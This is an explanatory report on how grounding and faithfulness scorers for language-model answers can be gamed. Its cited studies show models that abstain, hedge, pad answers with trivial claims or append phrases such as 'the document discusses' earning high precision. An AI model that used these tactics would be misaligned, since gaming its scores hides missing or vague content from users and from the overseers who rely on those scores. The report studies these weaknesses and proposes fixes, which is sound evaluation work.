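# Vague, hedged and abstaining answers that score well on grounding checks

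## What grounding scorers measure and why saying less can score well

A grounding scorer is an automatic method that rates how far a source text supports what a language model has written. The source may be a single document that a user pastes in, or a handful of passages that a search system fetches before the model answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Models that work from a source still add details it lacks, and sometimes contradict it. Checking their answers by hand is slow and expensive. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of checking one machine-written biography at four dollars.

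Grounding scorers check the statements in an answer, and most do not count omissions. A model can therefore score well by saying very little, or by making claims so vague that almost any source would support them.

### What goes in and what comes out

A basic grounding scorer takes an answer and a source text and returns a number. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the manual for one commercial scorer, describes a tool that takes one answer and up to 200 reference texts. It returns a score between 0 and 1 that roughly tracks the share of the answer's claims that the references support. A claim is one checkable statement. Google's tool treats each sentence as a single claim and skips sentences with nothing to check, such as "Here is what I found".

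Here, a reference supports a claim if it entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the reference is. A claim that is only partly entailed gets no credit. In one of Google's examples, the references describe the film *Titanic*. One sentence of the answer correctly names James Cameron as the director, and the next names Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as the stars. Winslet was in the film but Pitt was not, so the whole second sentence counts as unsupported and the answer scores 0.54.

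The user's question is not among those inputs. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a competing product that takes the question as an input and scores relevance separately. If the question is about the capital of Japan, a reply that London is the capital of the UK can be fully grounded and still fail on relevance.

People use these scores to rank models, filter answers and train models. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, publishes a leaderboard that ranks models by how a scorer rates their summaries of more than 7,700 articles. An AWS customer can filter answers by setting a threshold, such as 0.7, and blocking every answer that scores lower. In training, the score becomes part of the reward that a model learns to raise. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) lists several earlier projects that rewarded summarization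 models for consistency with the source.

### Three designs

The oldest scorer design still in wide use relies on a classifier from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The classifier returns a probability for each outcome. Laban and colleagues found that such classifiers make mistakes on long inputs. When they used a whole document as the premise and a whole summary as the hypothesis, the classifier gave a 0.91 probability of entailment to a summary whose last sentence had no support in the document.

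They fixed this by scoring each summary sentence separately. They paired it with every sentence in the document, ran the classifier on each pair, and kept the highest entailment score. They then averaged these scores across the summary. In the example with the bad last sentence, the three best scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average to 0.67. Deleting the last sentence raises the score to 0.985. That is the right edit here, since nothing in the document supports the sentence, but deleting an important sentence that is weakly supported would also raise the score.

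Later classifiers are trained directly on examples of faithful and unfaithful summaries. One is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, which is used for Vectara's leaderboard. It outputs a single probability of consistency, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives 0.5 as the recommended cut-off.

Question-answering checks compare a summary with its source indirectly, through questions. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020), one model writes questions whose answers are names and noun phrases in the summary. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average word overlap between the paired answers. In the paper's example, a garbled summary of a rugby report yields three questions. The scorer of a first try is Kevin Sinfield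 in the summary but Joel Moon in the report. The report contains no answer to the second question, and only the third pair of answers ("six matches") agrees.

Wang and colleagues point out that their formula reaches its maximum when the summary contains a subset of the information in the source. The size of the subset makes no difference, because the questions are drawn from the summary. Drawing questions from the source instead reveals what a summary omits. QuestEval, a later check, draws questions from both, and *TRUE* (2022) notes that it also weights questions by how relevant their answers are. Question-based checks can also overlap with the first design. Q², which *TRUE* also describes, compares the two answers with an entailment classifier instead of counting shared words.

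The third design splits the answer into claims and gives each claim a verdict. Min and colleagues split answers because a sentence from ChatGPT held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and about 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones, so a single verdict on a sentence often can't show which pieces are supported. Language models now usually do both the splitting and the judging. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), for instance, a prompted model breaks the response into short self-contained statements, and a judge model labels each one against retrieved evidence. Some scorers skip the splitting. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the full response and the full document to three judge models, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail the response.

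### Precision, and what it leaves out

The claim-by-claim design gives the plainest formula:

precision = supported claims ÷ total claims

Min and colleagues call this fraction the FActScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) calls it factuality and pairs it with a second term for helpfulness. The other two designs compute something similar without explicitly counting claims, at least when the questions come from the answer.

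The formula gives every claim equal weight, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists among the method's basic assumptions. A remark that a drug has side effects counts for as much as the figure for how often they occur. The model under test also determines how many claims are in the denominator and which ones. When they introduced the score, Min and colleagues wrote that it does not penalize a model for abstaining often or stating fewer facts, and they recommended publishing the abstention rate and the average number of facts beside it.

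Precision doesn't measure coverage or specificity. Coverage is the share of the question's key facts that the answer states correctly. Specificity is how many possibilities a single claim rules out. For example, "recovery took seven days" is more specific than "recovery took about a week" because it rules out six days and eight days, which "about a week" allows.

### Why a weaker claim is a safer claim

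Suppose a source entails a claim C, and C in turn entails some weaker claim W. Then the source entails W as well. The same ordering holds when support is a matter of probability. Every situation in which C is true is also one in which W is true, so

P(W | source) ≥ P(C | source)

Weakening a claim can leave its chance of being right unchanged or raise it, and can never lower it. This is the weakening principle.

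*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) bases a working method on this principle. It counts an output as correct when a reference text entails it. In its example, the question is where Abraham Lincoln was born, and the reference is Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky. That reference entails both "in Kentucky" and "in the United States". An output with no claims also counts as correct, by the convention that every text entails the empty output, and the paper's guarantee depends on this convention. The method removes the least certain claims from an answer until the estimated risk of error falls below a chosen level. It raised the share of fully correct answers among GPT-4's biographies from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims.

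That is a fairly good trade-off. Rehman and Yeh (2026) got a much worse one in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, when they applied the same idea to questions that need evidence from several retrieval steps, with a target of 95%. The share of responses without an unsupported claim rose from between 56% and 76% to between 96% and 97%, depending on the model and dataset. But an empty response counts as fully supported, and only 10% to 51% of the responses had anything left in them. The experiment used only 60 questions per dataset, and it ranked claims by text similarity, which is probably a cruder guide than the uncertainty estimates that Mohri and Hashimoto drew from GPT-4. Still, someone who saw only the 96% couldn't tell that most of these systems had largely stopped answering.

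Shortening a claim can make it stronger rather than weaker. *TriQua* (2026) instructs its judge model to reject a claim that has lost a restricting word, as when "electric cars" becomes "cars". Dropping "electric" makes the claim stronger because it then applies to all cars. Some vague-sounding sentences overreach in the same way. "The drug speeds up recovery" is shorter than "recovery was faster among adults who took the drug", but it also covers children, whom the trial may never have included.

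### A worked example

In an invented example, the three-sentence source reads, "A trial enrolled 240 adults. The drug cut median recovery from 9 days to 7. Twelve patients stopped because of nausea." The question is how well the drug works and what its side effects are.

Now imagine an ideal scorer, one that detects entailment without error, and let it treat each sentence of an answer as one claim.

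| Type of answer | Text | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and correct | "The drug cut median recovery from 9 days to 7. Twelve patients stopped because of nausea." | 2 of 2 | 1.0 |
| Specific, one wrong number | "The drug cut median recovery from 9 days to 5. Twelve patients stopped because of nausea." | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Generic | "Recovery was faster with the drug. Some patients had side effects." | 2 of 2 | 1.0 |
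| Hedged | "The drug may have shortened recovery. Nausea may have been a problem for some patients." | 2 of 2 | 1.0 |
| Abstention | "The document does not say." | 0 of 1, or no claims | 0, or undefined |

The generic answer ties with the specific correct one and beats the answer with the wrong number. The second of those results is defensible. A patient who expects to recover in five days has a false belief, and some readers would rather have a vague truth. The tie is much harder to defend, because the first answer contains everything in the generic one and a good deal more. (So, for that matter, does the single sentence "The trial enrolled 240 adults" score 1.0, and it answers neither half of the question.)

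Coverage separates the two answers only if it is counted strictly. The two facts that matter are the change in recovery time and the withdrawals because of nausea. If stating a fact means giving its figures, the specific correct answer covers both and the generic answer covers neither. Under a lenient count, the generic answer might get credit for mentioning both topics. Specificity is then needed to tell the answers apart, because "from 9 days to 7" rules out every other pair of numbers, while "faster" rules out only no change and a slowdown.

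The 0.5 for the answer with the wrong number depends on how the scorer splits the answer into claims. If it splits the answer into four claims (the 9 days, the 5 days, the twelve withdrawals and the reason for them), three hold and the precision is 0.75. If the two sentences are joined with "and", a scorer that treats each sentence as one claim gives 0. The generic answer's lead can therefore range from 0.25 to 1 for the same error. This is also a problem in practice. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that two scoring runs over the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

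The abstention row is hard to score because the result depends on whether the scorer treats the answer as a claim. Read as a claim about the source, "the document does not say" is false here, since the document contains the answer, and an ideal scorer gives it 0. If the extraction step finds no claim, precision is zero divided by zero and has to be set by convention. Min and colleagues leave abstentions out of the average. Rehman and Yeh count an empty response as a success. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives responses without claims a precision of zero. For one of the methods it tests, leaving those responses out instead raises precision from 0.101 to 0.781.

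### The arithmetic of risk

Each specific claim in an answer could be wrong, and under the rule that Jacovi and colleagues use, one error fails the whole response. If a model makes ten independent claims, each 90% likely to be right, its response passes with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it keeps all ten but weakens them slightly, so that each is 99% likely to be right, the response passes about 90% of the time. Making only one of the original claims would also give a 90% pass rate.

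Average precision, by contrast, doesn't depend on length alone. Ten claims that are each 90% likely to be right have an expected precision of 0.9, and so do two. A model can raise its average by leaving out or blurring the claims most likely to be wrong, which often come late in an answer. Min and colleagues found that precision fell toward the end of the biographies they studied, so a model that stopped early would have scored higher. One likely reason, they suggest, is that early errors lead to later ones. If so, errors aren't independent, and the chance that all ten claims are right is higher than the 35% that independence implies, reaching 90% in the extreme case where the claims are all right or all wrong together.

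*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) shows that precision can stay steady while coverage falls sharply. Most sources come without a list of the facts that matter, so Santillana used Formula 1 timing data, from which a program can derive the complete list for each race decision, and asked six models to explain those decisions in three languages. One of them, grok-4.3, had a precision of 0.88 in English and 0.89 in Portuguese, but its coverage was 0.84 in English and 0.46 in Portuguese, where it made about half as many claims. A content filter had removed 71 of the English cases, so the two sets do not match exactly, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The English figures also show that high precision does not require brevity.

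### Ideal and real scorers

The weakening principle describes an ideal scorer, and real scorers depart from it in both directions. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers and prompted judge models with human labels on four sets of summaries. The best averaged below 78% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The judges were models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. Accuracy on the hardest set rose from 69% to 84% when the judge could consult human annotations of other summaries of the same article.

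Some of the departures count against weak claims. The stricter of AWS's two settings lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences, so "some patients had side effects" might lose points against a source that mentions only nausea. Other departures favor weak claims. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) got higher scores from several widely used scorers by adding phrases with no factual content.

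## Generic statements and sentences without content

Vague or empty text does not always score well. Several older scorers gave the emptiest replies their lowest scores, lower than they gave to replies that were partly made up. Santillana writes that a metric based only on precision rates uninformative output as near-perfect, but this is true of only some uninformative text.

How a grounding check scores nearly empty text depends on the kind of text. Some text makes a weak claim, such as "some patients had side effects" in the drug-trial example. It conveys a little about the subject, and an ideal scorer has to accept it because the source entails it. Conversational filler, such as "Hello there!", conveys nothing about the subject and is neither true nor false. Entailment doesn't apply to it, so its score depends on how the scorer's designers chose to handle it, or on whatever the classifier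 happens to output if they never considered it. Sentences about the document itself, such as "The document discusses a trial," are true of many documents and give the reader a topic without any of the findings.

### Filler in older scorers

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced BEGIN, a benchmark for testing how well scorers judge chatbot replies. The researchers trained four language models (GPT-2, T5 and two systems designed for conversations about documents), each on three collections of conversations. The models then wrote 12,288 replies, each based on a passage and the previous turn of a conversation. Three people labeled each reply, with the majority deciding the label. About 70% of the replies were "not attributable", meaning they contained at least some information that the passage didn't support. Another 23.5% were fully attributable,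 and 6.4% were generic.

Annotators used the generic label for replies too bland or unspecific to share any new information. These included greetings and "I don't know about that", but also vague remarks on the passage's topic, so the label mixes filler with some weak claims. Dziri and colleagues added it because they thought a scorer shouldn't penalize an ordinary acknowledgment as heavily as a misleading statement.

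Most of the scorers they tested rated generic replies as low as replies with unsupported information, or lower. The median generic reply scored below the median reply with unsupported information on three scorers that count words shared with the passage and three that measure similarity in meaning. Q², a question-based scorer that compares answers with an entailment classifier, gave higher scores to fully attributable replies but did not distinguish generic replies from unattributable ones.

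The likely reason is that these scorers responded largely to copied wording. One model in the study received facts about television, including that Ringo Starr had narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine* and that Pokémon had more than 750 episodes. It replied that Ringo Starr created Pokémon, which appeared on television in 1952. This reply is nonsense, but it shares several words with the passage, while "Hello there!" shares none. Across the benchmark, unattributable replies that copied phrases from the passage scored higher on average than fully attributable replies that paraphrased it.

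Dziri and colleagues also tested entailment classifiers, and none exceeded 46% on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses. They averaged F1 over the three labels, and picking labels at random would have given about 28%. To use classifiers trained on ordinary entailment data, they matched that task's "neutral" label to their own "generic" label. A classifier that called "Hello there!" neutral was therefore correct, but a grounding scorer built on the same classifier would mark the reply down because neutral text isn't entailed. So the low F1 scores don't show that generic replies got low entailment scores. The pairing also penalized classifiers for calling an invented detail neutral when the passage neither confirmed nor denied it. Neutral is the usual entailment label for such a detail, but the right label here was "not attributable". Training T5 on examples made for this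 task raised its F1 from 34.6% to 45.9%.

All of these scorers are old, and BEGIN is mostly useful as history, though it does show that a scorer can reject filler for the wrong reason.

### "The document discusses"

Ramprasad and Wallace got the opposite result with sentences about the document. To find a phrase that would raise scores for any document, they took each scorer's top-scoring 20% of summaries and ranked the two-word sequences in them by TF-IDF, a statistic that favors terms common in one body of text and rare elsewhere. The 100 highest-ranked sequences included "the document" and "document discusses". They combined these two into "the document discusses", which is not a complete sentence. They also wrote a phrase asserting that the summary is accurate, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

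They tested each phrase first in place of a summary and then at the end of a real one. Alone, the phrases scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on four scorers. These were SummaC-Conv, a version of the sentence-by-sentence scorer by Laban and colleagues, and UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which are models trained to rate text or check claims. Adding a phrase to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15. Correcting a real error typically raised scores by about the same amount, except on SummaC-Conv, where corrections didn't raise them at all. Adding a phrase often raised scores more than replacing a small summarization model with GPT-4 or Gemini.

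Scores from GPT-4o-mini, the prompted language model in the study, barely changed, but the model sometimes relied on background knowledge instead of the document. When a document contradicted common knowledge, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a false but supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake on accurate documents. The effect is small, but it could matter for generic statements, which a judge model is likely to recognize as true.

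Ramprasad and Wallace give some individual scores, which they chose for effect. The last column below, added here, is the plain average of the first two scores.

| Scorer | Summary | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase added | Average of summary and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
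| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The MiniCheck summary, a claim that water has a "structural memory", originally scored near zero. Adding three words brought the score very close to a 0.5 cut-off. Averaging explains the whole rise for UniEval and MiniCheck. The SummaC-Conv and AlignScore scores were higher than the average, so in those two examples the added phrase seems to have also raised the original claim's score.

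One objection is that these inputs are out of distribution, meaning unlike the scorers' training data, so nobody should expect sensible scores for them. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people usually present such scorers as able to score any pair of document and summary. This is a good answer for the phrases added to real summaries, because plenty of ordinary summaries contain "the document discusses", which is how the phrase turned up. It is less convincing for the phrase alone, because no normal summarizer would produce only those three words.

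The same study found that adding true content can also raise scores. The researchers had GPT-4 take a sentence from the source, as irrelevant to the summary as possible, and add it to a summary that contained an error. Most scorers' ratings rose disproportionately, in many cases by as much as when the error was fixed. The two exceptions were GPT-4o-mini and QuestEval, but QuestEval didn't respond to corrections either.

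### Why the two studies disagree

The two results fit together once it is clear how a scorer combines its sentence scores. Suppose an answer has n sentences with an average score of s, and someone adds a sentence that scores f. The average changes by

(f − s) ÷ (n + 1)

Adding a sentence therefore raises an answer's score only if the sentence scores above the answer's current average. If an answer has three sentences that average 0.7, adding "the document discusses", at 0.98, raises the average by 0.07, while adding a greeting that scores 0.05 lowers it by about 0.16. The gain is largest for short answers and low-scoring ones, and most of the hand-picked examples above are both.

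The kind of text matters most. Dziri and colleagues studied chat, where a generic reply was often the entire reply and had little in common with the passage. The researchers in the later study chose their phrases because they came from the vocabulary of highly rated summaries.

The effect of filler also depends on the scorer. Under the rule that Jacovi and colleagues use, one unsupported claim fails the whole response, so an extra sentence can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Other scorers drop sentences with nothing to check, as Google's tool does with "Here is what I found." In Google Cloud's examples, an answer with that opening and one real claim scores 0.99, the same as an answer with two real claims and no opening, so the filler has no visible effect there.

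### Trivial claims

Dropping greetings does not remove weak claims, because they are real claims and the evidence supports them. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how much such claims can raise a score. They tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model, to write biographies made up of vague and obvious facts, and scored them with FActScore, using Wikipedia as the evidence. Precision rose from 54.0% for the original model's biographies to 83.0% for the uninformative ones. A version that repeated easy facts in different words scored 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a far weaker and older model, scored 82.2% after they tuned it to write uninformative biographies.

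The advantage was smaller on other subjects. The tuned Mistral model's uninformative answers scored between 83% and 89% on every subject, but its ordinary answers often scored nearly as high. On culture and entertainment, the ordinary answers scored 81.5% and the uninformative ones 88.7%. On medical questions, which needed a different scorer that searches the web, the two scored 83.4% and 83.6%. Trivial claims don't get full marks from real scorers, so they help mostly when an ordinary answer would have contained many errors.

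Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows that this danger is real. They took a set of biographies and turned each supported claim into a false one with 50% probability, then padded them with sentences from the tuned models. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals.

Their remedy, also called CORE, removes trivial and repeated claims before the scorer checks anything. It drops any claim entailed by a list of statements that are true of nearly any subject of the relevant kind, which for biographies might include "this person exists" and "this person is famous". From the remaining claims, it picks a set in which none entails another, giving more weight to informative ones, so "was a pilot" doesn't count separately from "was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11". With CORE, scores for the uninformative biographies fell from 83.0% to 36.2% and scores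 for the repetitive ones from 78.0% to 21.9%, while the ordinary ones lost only about four points. Scores for GPT-2's uninformative biographies fell below 1%.

However, the filter lowered the scores of ordinary answers to the medical questions by 12 points. It also needs a suitable list for each subject, which a person or a language model has to write. For example, a list made for biographies would not filter out "many drugs have side effects".

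Newer scorers still give credit for trivial claims. VeriScore, released in 2024, extracts only the claims it treats as verifiable and checks them against web search results. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* used it in 2026 to compare several ways of training a model to be accurate. One prompt asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model replied that it had no information about him, then said that garden designers in general consider the climate and soil in their designs. VeriScore marked these claims as supported. The response scored 0.93 on a slightly stricter version of precision and 0 for relevance.

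Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies for each method that gave full-length answers. Filtering them out lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general factual requests. Both figures probably overstate the problem of generic text. The language model that did the filtering was often too strict, since human annotators agreed with only 55% of its removals. It also removed some claims that were specific but about the wrong subject. For example, one model that was asked about Rangi Te Kanawa gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa.

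VeriScore also lets through text that isn't a claim. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, it extracted bare song titles such as "Come to Jesus" and labeled them supported. Two of the researchers checked 300 extracted claims by hand, and both judged that 24 of them weren't claims. The sample wasn't random, so 8% is not an estimate of the overall rate, but it shows that extraction doesn't reliably remove fragments.

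General remarks about a profession are easier to support from the web than from a single document. A strict grounding scorer accepts a generic statement only if the source entails it, so many true generalities fail. For example, it would reject the remark about soil if the page about Diego Suarez's life never mentioned the subject. When the same researchers rechecked their biographies against each person's Wikipedia article, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Many of the other claims must have been specific facts that the article omitted, but filler about garden designers would tend to fail too.

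DeepEval, an open-source testing toolkit, counts ambiguous claims as faithful by default, though it has an option to stop doing so. A claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts might well pass under the default setting.

The amount of trivial material that reaches the checking stage also depends on which tool extracts the claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compared four extraction methods. After filtering, which removed claims from sentences that human annotators had marked as containing no facts, it had 7,158 claims from VeriScore, 11,350 from Claimify (the paper's own method), 15,020 from SAFE and 16,263 from DnD. A precision of 0.8 can therefore mean quite different things for different methods, since DnD produced more than twice as many claims as VeriScore.

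### When no claims remain

A scorer that removes greetings, fragments and trivial claims will sometimes have nothing left to score. Precision is then zero divided by zero, so someone has to choose its value. This affects any tool that divides supported claims by total claims, including the open-source toolkit Ragas. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* recommends having the judge model list the claims and ordinary code do the arithmetic. This sensible approach also puts the choice of value in code that anyone can read.

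The choice can matter more than the quality of the answers. In a set of 100 answers, for example, 60 might each contain ten claims, eight of them supported, and the other 40 might contain no claims.

| Treatment of an answer without claims | Its score | Average over the 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | None | 0.80 |
| Count it as a success | 1 | 0.88 |
| Count it as a failure | 0 | 0.48 |
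| Add one to every answer's claim count | 0 | 0.44 |

All four are in use. Min and colleagues leave such answers out, Rehman and Yeh count them as successes, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* scores them as zero. FactGRPO, one of the training methods that paper examines, adds one to the denominator. The main part of its reward is S ÷ (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total. This avoids division by zero but also lowers every score above zero. An answer whose only claim is supported gets 0.5, and one with ten claims, all supported, gets 0.91.

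Leaving empty answers out of the average hides how many there are and lets a model raise its average by giving an empty answer to any question where it would have scored below that average. Counting empty answers as successes is worse, because an empty answer then outscores every answer that contains an error. Scoring them as zero removes both incentives but can be unfair to very short answers. An extractor may find no claim in a correct one-word reply, which then gets the same zero as a greeting.

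The jump from 0.101 to 0.781 mentioned earlier belongs to FAITH, another method in that comparison. FAITH was trained on short answers and tends to reply with a single word. The ratio of those two numbers implies that VeriScore could extract claims from only about 13% of its responses to the general factual requests, or 32 of 248. The higher figure covers only those 32 responses.

Google's manual gives no rule for an answer made up entirely of sentences that its tool skips. Anyone who uses the score to filter answers would benefit from testing such an answer first.

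## Hedged claims

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may", "some" or "reportedly". The weakening principle implies that adding "may" to a claim should never lower its score. In practice it can, because scorers handle hedges differently and the language models that judge answers often react to an uncertain tone.

Given the sentence "The drug may shorten recovery for some patients", a scorer can remove "may" and check whether the source supports "The drug shortens recovery for some patients". It can instead keep "may" and check the weaker claim, or discard the sentence as uncheckable.

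### Three treatments of one sentence

Suppose an answer contains that sentence and one other, "Twelve patients stopped because of nausea", which the source supports. The table shows the precision an ideal scorer would give this answer under each treatment. The three sources differ only in what they report about recovery.

| Source on recovery | Remove "may" | Keep "may" | Discard the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
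| "The drug cut median recovery from 9 days to 7." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "The drug may shorten recovery for some patients." | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Removing "may" penalizes an answer that repeats a cautious source word for word. Keeping it credits an answer that is as cautious as its source, but also gives full marks to one that hedges a firm result. Discarding the sentence gives 1.0 every time, so a model could add any number of "may" sentences without lowering its score. If the hedged sentence were the entire answer, discarding it would leave no claims, and the score would depend on the scorer's rule for empty answers.

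"For some patients" is also a hedge. Removing it as well would broaden the claim, and a strict scorer could then fail it even against the source that reports the drop from 9 days to 7.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) keeps the hedges in an answer's claims. Its prompt has a model copy each claim word for word, however implausible, so that the check applies to what the answer asserted.

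Claimify, the extractor from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, often discards hedged claims. It dropped the sentence "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan" because "could" signals speculation. But its instructions leave a sentence about what "some economists anticipate" unchanged, presumably because anyone can check what economists have predicted. Another sentence said that human activities threaten some organisms, which may not survive much longer. Claimify kept the part with "some" and cut the part with "may". It also runs each sentence through a model three times and keeps it if at least two runs find something verifiable, so a borderline hedge could be kept or dropped.

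It is hard to predict how VeriScore would treat the drug sentence. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) instructs the extracting model to skip hypotheticals and gives "would be" and the subjunctive as examples, but the instruction doesn't mention "may".

Hedges can also disappear by accident when a model rewrites an answer as short claims. Song and colleagues noticed that a smaller model they had trained to extract claims sometimes missed small words. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) automatically check extracted claims for compound clauses, lost names or numbers, and repetition. These checks would not catch a missing "may", so the hedge survives only if the model that splits the answer keeps it.

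### What each kind of hedge does to entailment

A claim of possibility, such as "The drug may shorten recovery", can mean that some evidence points that way, or only that nothing rules it out. In the second sense, the claim is consistent even with a page that covers only the drug's price, which doesn't rule out an effect on recovery. A trial in which median recovery took 9 days with and without the drug wouldn't refute "may shorten recovery for some patients" either, since the drug could have helped a few people recover sooner while others took longer.

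A hedged claim's score depends on whether the scorer requires support or only penalizes contradictions. In a human study by Song and colleagues, annotators compared 320 claims of all kinds with web search results and found 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and 2.8% contradicted. A scorer that penalized only contradictions would have passed 97% of those claims. VeriScore avoids this by counting inconclusive claims as unsupported.

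Annotators can disagree about these words as well. One claim in that study listed traits that "can be chosen", but according to the evidence, parents "could" in theory select embryos for such traits. Two annotators accepted the claim, and the third called it inconclusive because "could" didn't show that anyone can choose these traits.

A claim with a vague quantity, such as "some patients had nausea", follows from both "twelve patients had nausea" and "nearly all patients had nausea". Only evidence that nobody had nausea would refute it. In conversation, "some" usually suggests "not all" and often "not many", so the claim could mislead a reader even though the source entails it.

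The approximate claim "recovery took about a week" is supported by a source that gives seven days and refuted by one that gives 20. Approximation usually gives up less information than other kinds of hedge because a figure that is too high or too low can still prove the claim wrong. It is hard to decide how wide "about" is, though, and judges might disagree on whether nine days counts.

**Attribution.** Adding "according to the manufacturer" to "the drug shortens recovery" turns a claim about the drug into a claim about what the manufacturer said, which the source then has to support instead. The new claim isn't strictly weaker, because it doesn't follow from the original. A drug can work without its maker saying so. Claimify's instructions require attributions to be kept, so "John highlights the importance of transparent communication" must not become "transparent communication is important".

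A bare "reportedly" names nobody, so almost any source that makes the claim will support it. It may also do little to warn readers, at least when they are language models. In *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), most of the five models tested acted on a "reportedly" claim as if it were a flat assertion, though they were more cautious about "probably".

### How an uncertain tone affects judges

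Ideally, a hedge should affect an answer's score only by changing what the answer claims. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee et al., 2024) found that language models used as judges often marked answers down just for sounding unsure.

The study used 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing, each with a reference answer and a human verdict on whether it was correct. GPT-4o then produced versions with a confident phrase, such as "I am confident that", or an uncertain one, such as "I'm not sure, but", and people checked that the results read naturally. The facts in each answer stayed the same, so a sound judge should have given every version the same verdict.

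The table shows how many of GPT-4's 844 correct answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Uncertain phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Adding an uncertain phrase made GPT-4o, by reputation the strongest model in the study, reject about a fifth of the correct answers it had accepted without one. The same phrases raised GPT-4o's accuracy on GPT-4's wrong answers from 82.1% to 88.6%, because they made it more likely to reject answers in general. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more answers when they included an uncertain phrase. The phrases barely affected human judges, whose accuracy on a sample of 100 answers was 87.3% without an added phrase and 87.0% with an uncertain one.

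The bias could also reverse a ranking. When Llama-3-70B compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added phrases expressing uncertainty to GPT-4o's answers alone, the share fell to 22.8%.

It isn't clear how far this applies to grounding. The judges compared short answers with a reference answer, whereas a grounding scorer compares claims with a document. The added phrases also described the writer's confidence, while "some" and "about" are part of the claim itself. A few of the phrases resembled refusals. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gave one, and a judge could arguably fail it for not committing itself. All five judges are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current ones. The results are mainly a reason to test a judge with and without hedges before relying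 on it.

### Whether hedges track a model's confidence

Hedges would help readers if models used them consistently when unsure. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They examined only whether a model uses a word like "perhaps" consistently, even if it uses the word differently from people.

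A model's confidence in a sentence was estimated by asking it the same question several more times and counting the new answers that contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten contradict it, the confidence is 0.8. Averaging these scores over all the sentences in which a model wrote "perhaps" shows how confident that model is, on average, when it uses the word.

Within a single dataset, these averages predicted a model's confidence in new sentences fairly well. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on a 0-to-1 scale, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied averages from one dataset to another, the error rose for every model, to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

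Models also used different hedges at similar levels of confidence. Most models seemed to rank the hedges in much the same order across datasets, but this was partly because the researchers counted "no hedge" as an option. Without it, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B dropped from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers can therefore probably learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from whether it chooses "perhaps" or "likely". The confidence estimate is also limited, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as highly confident.

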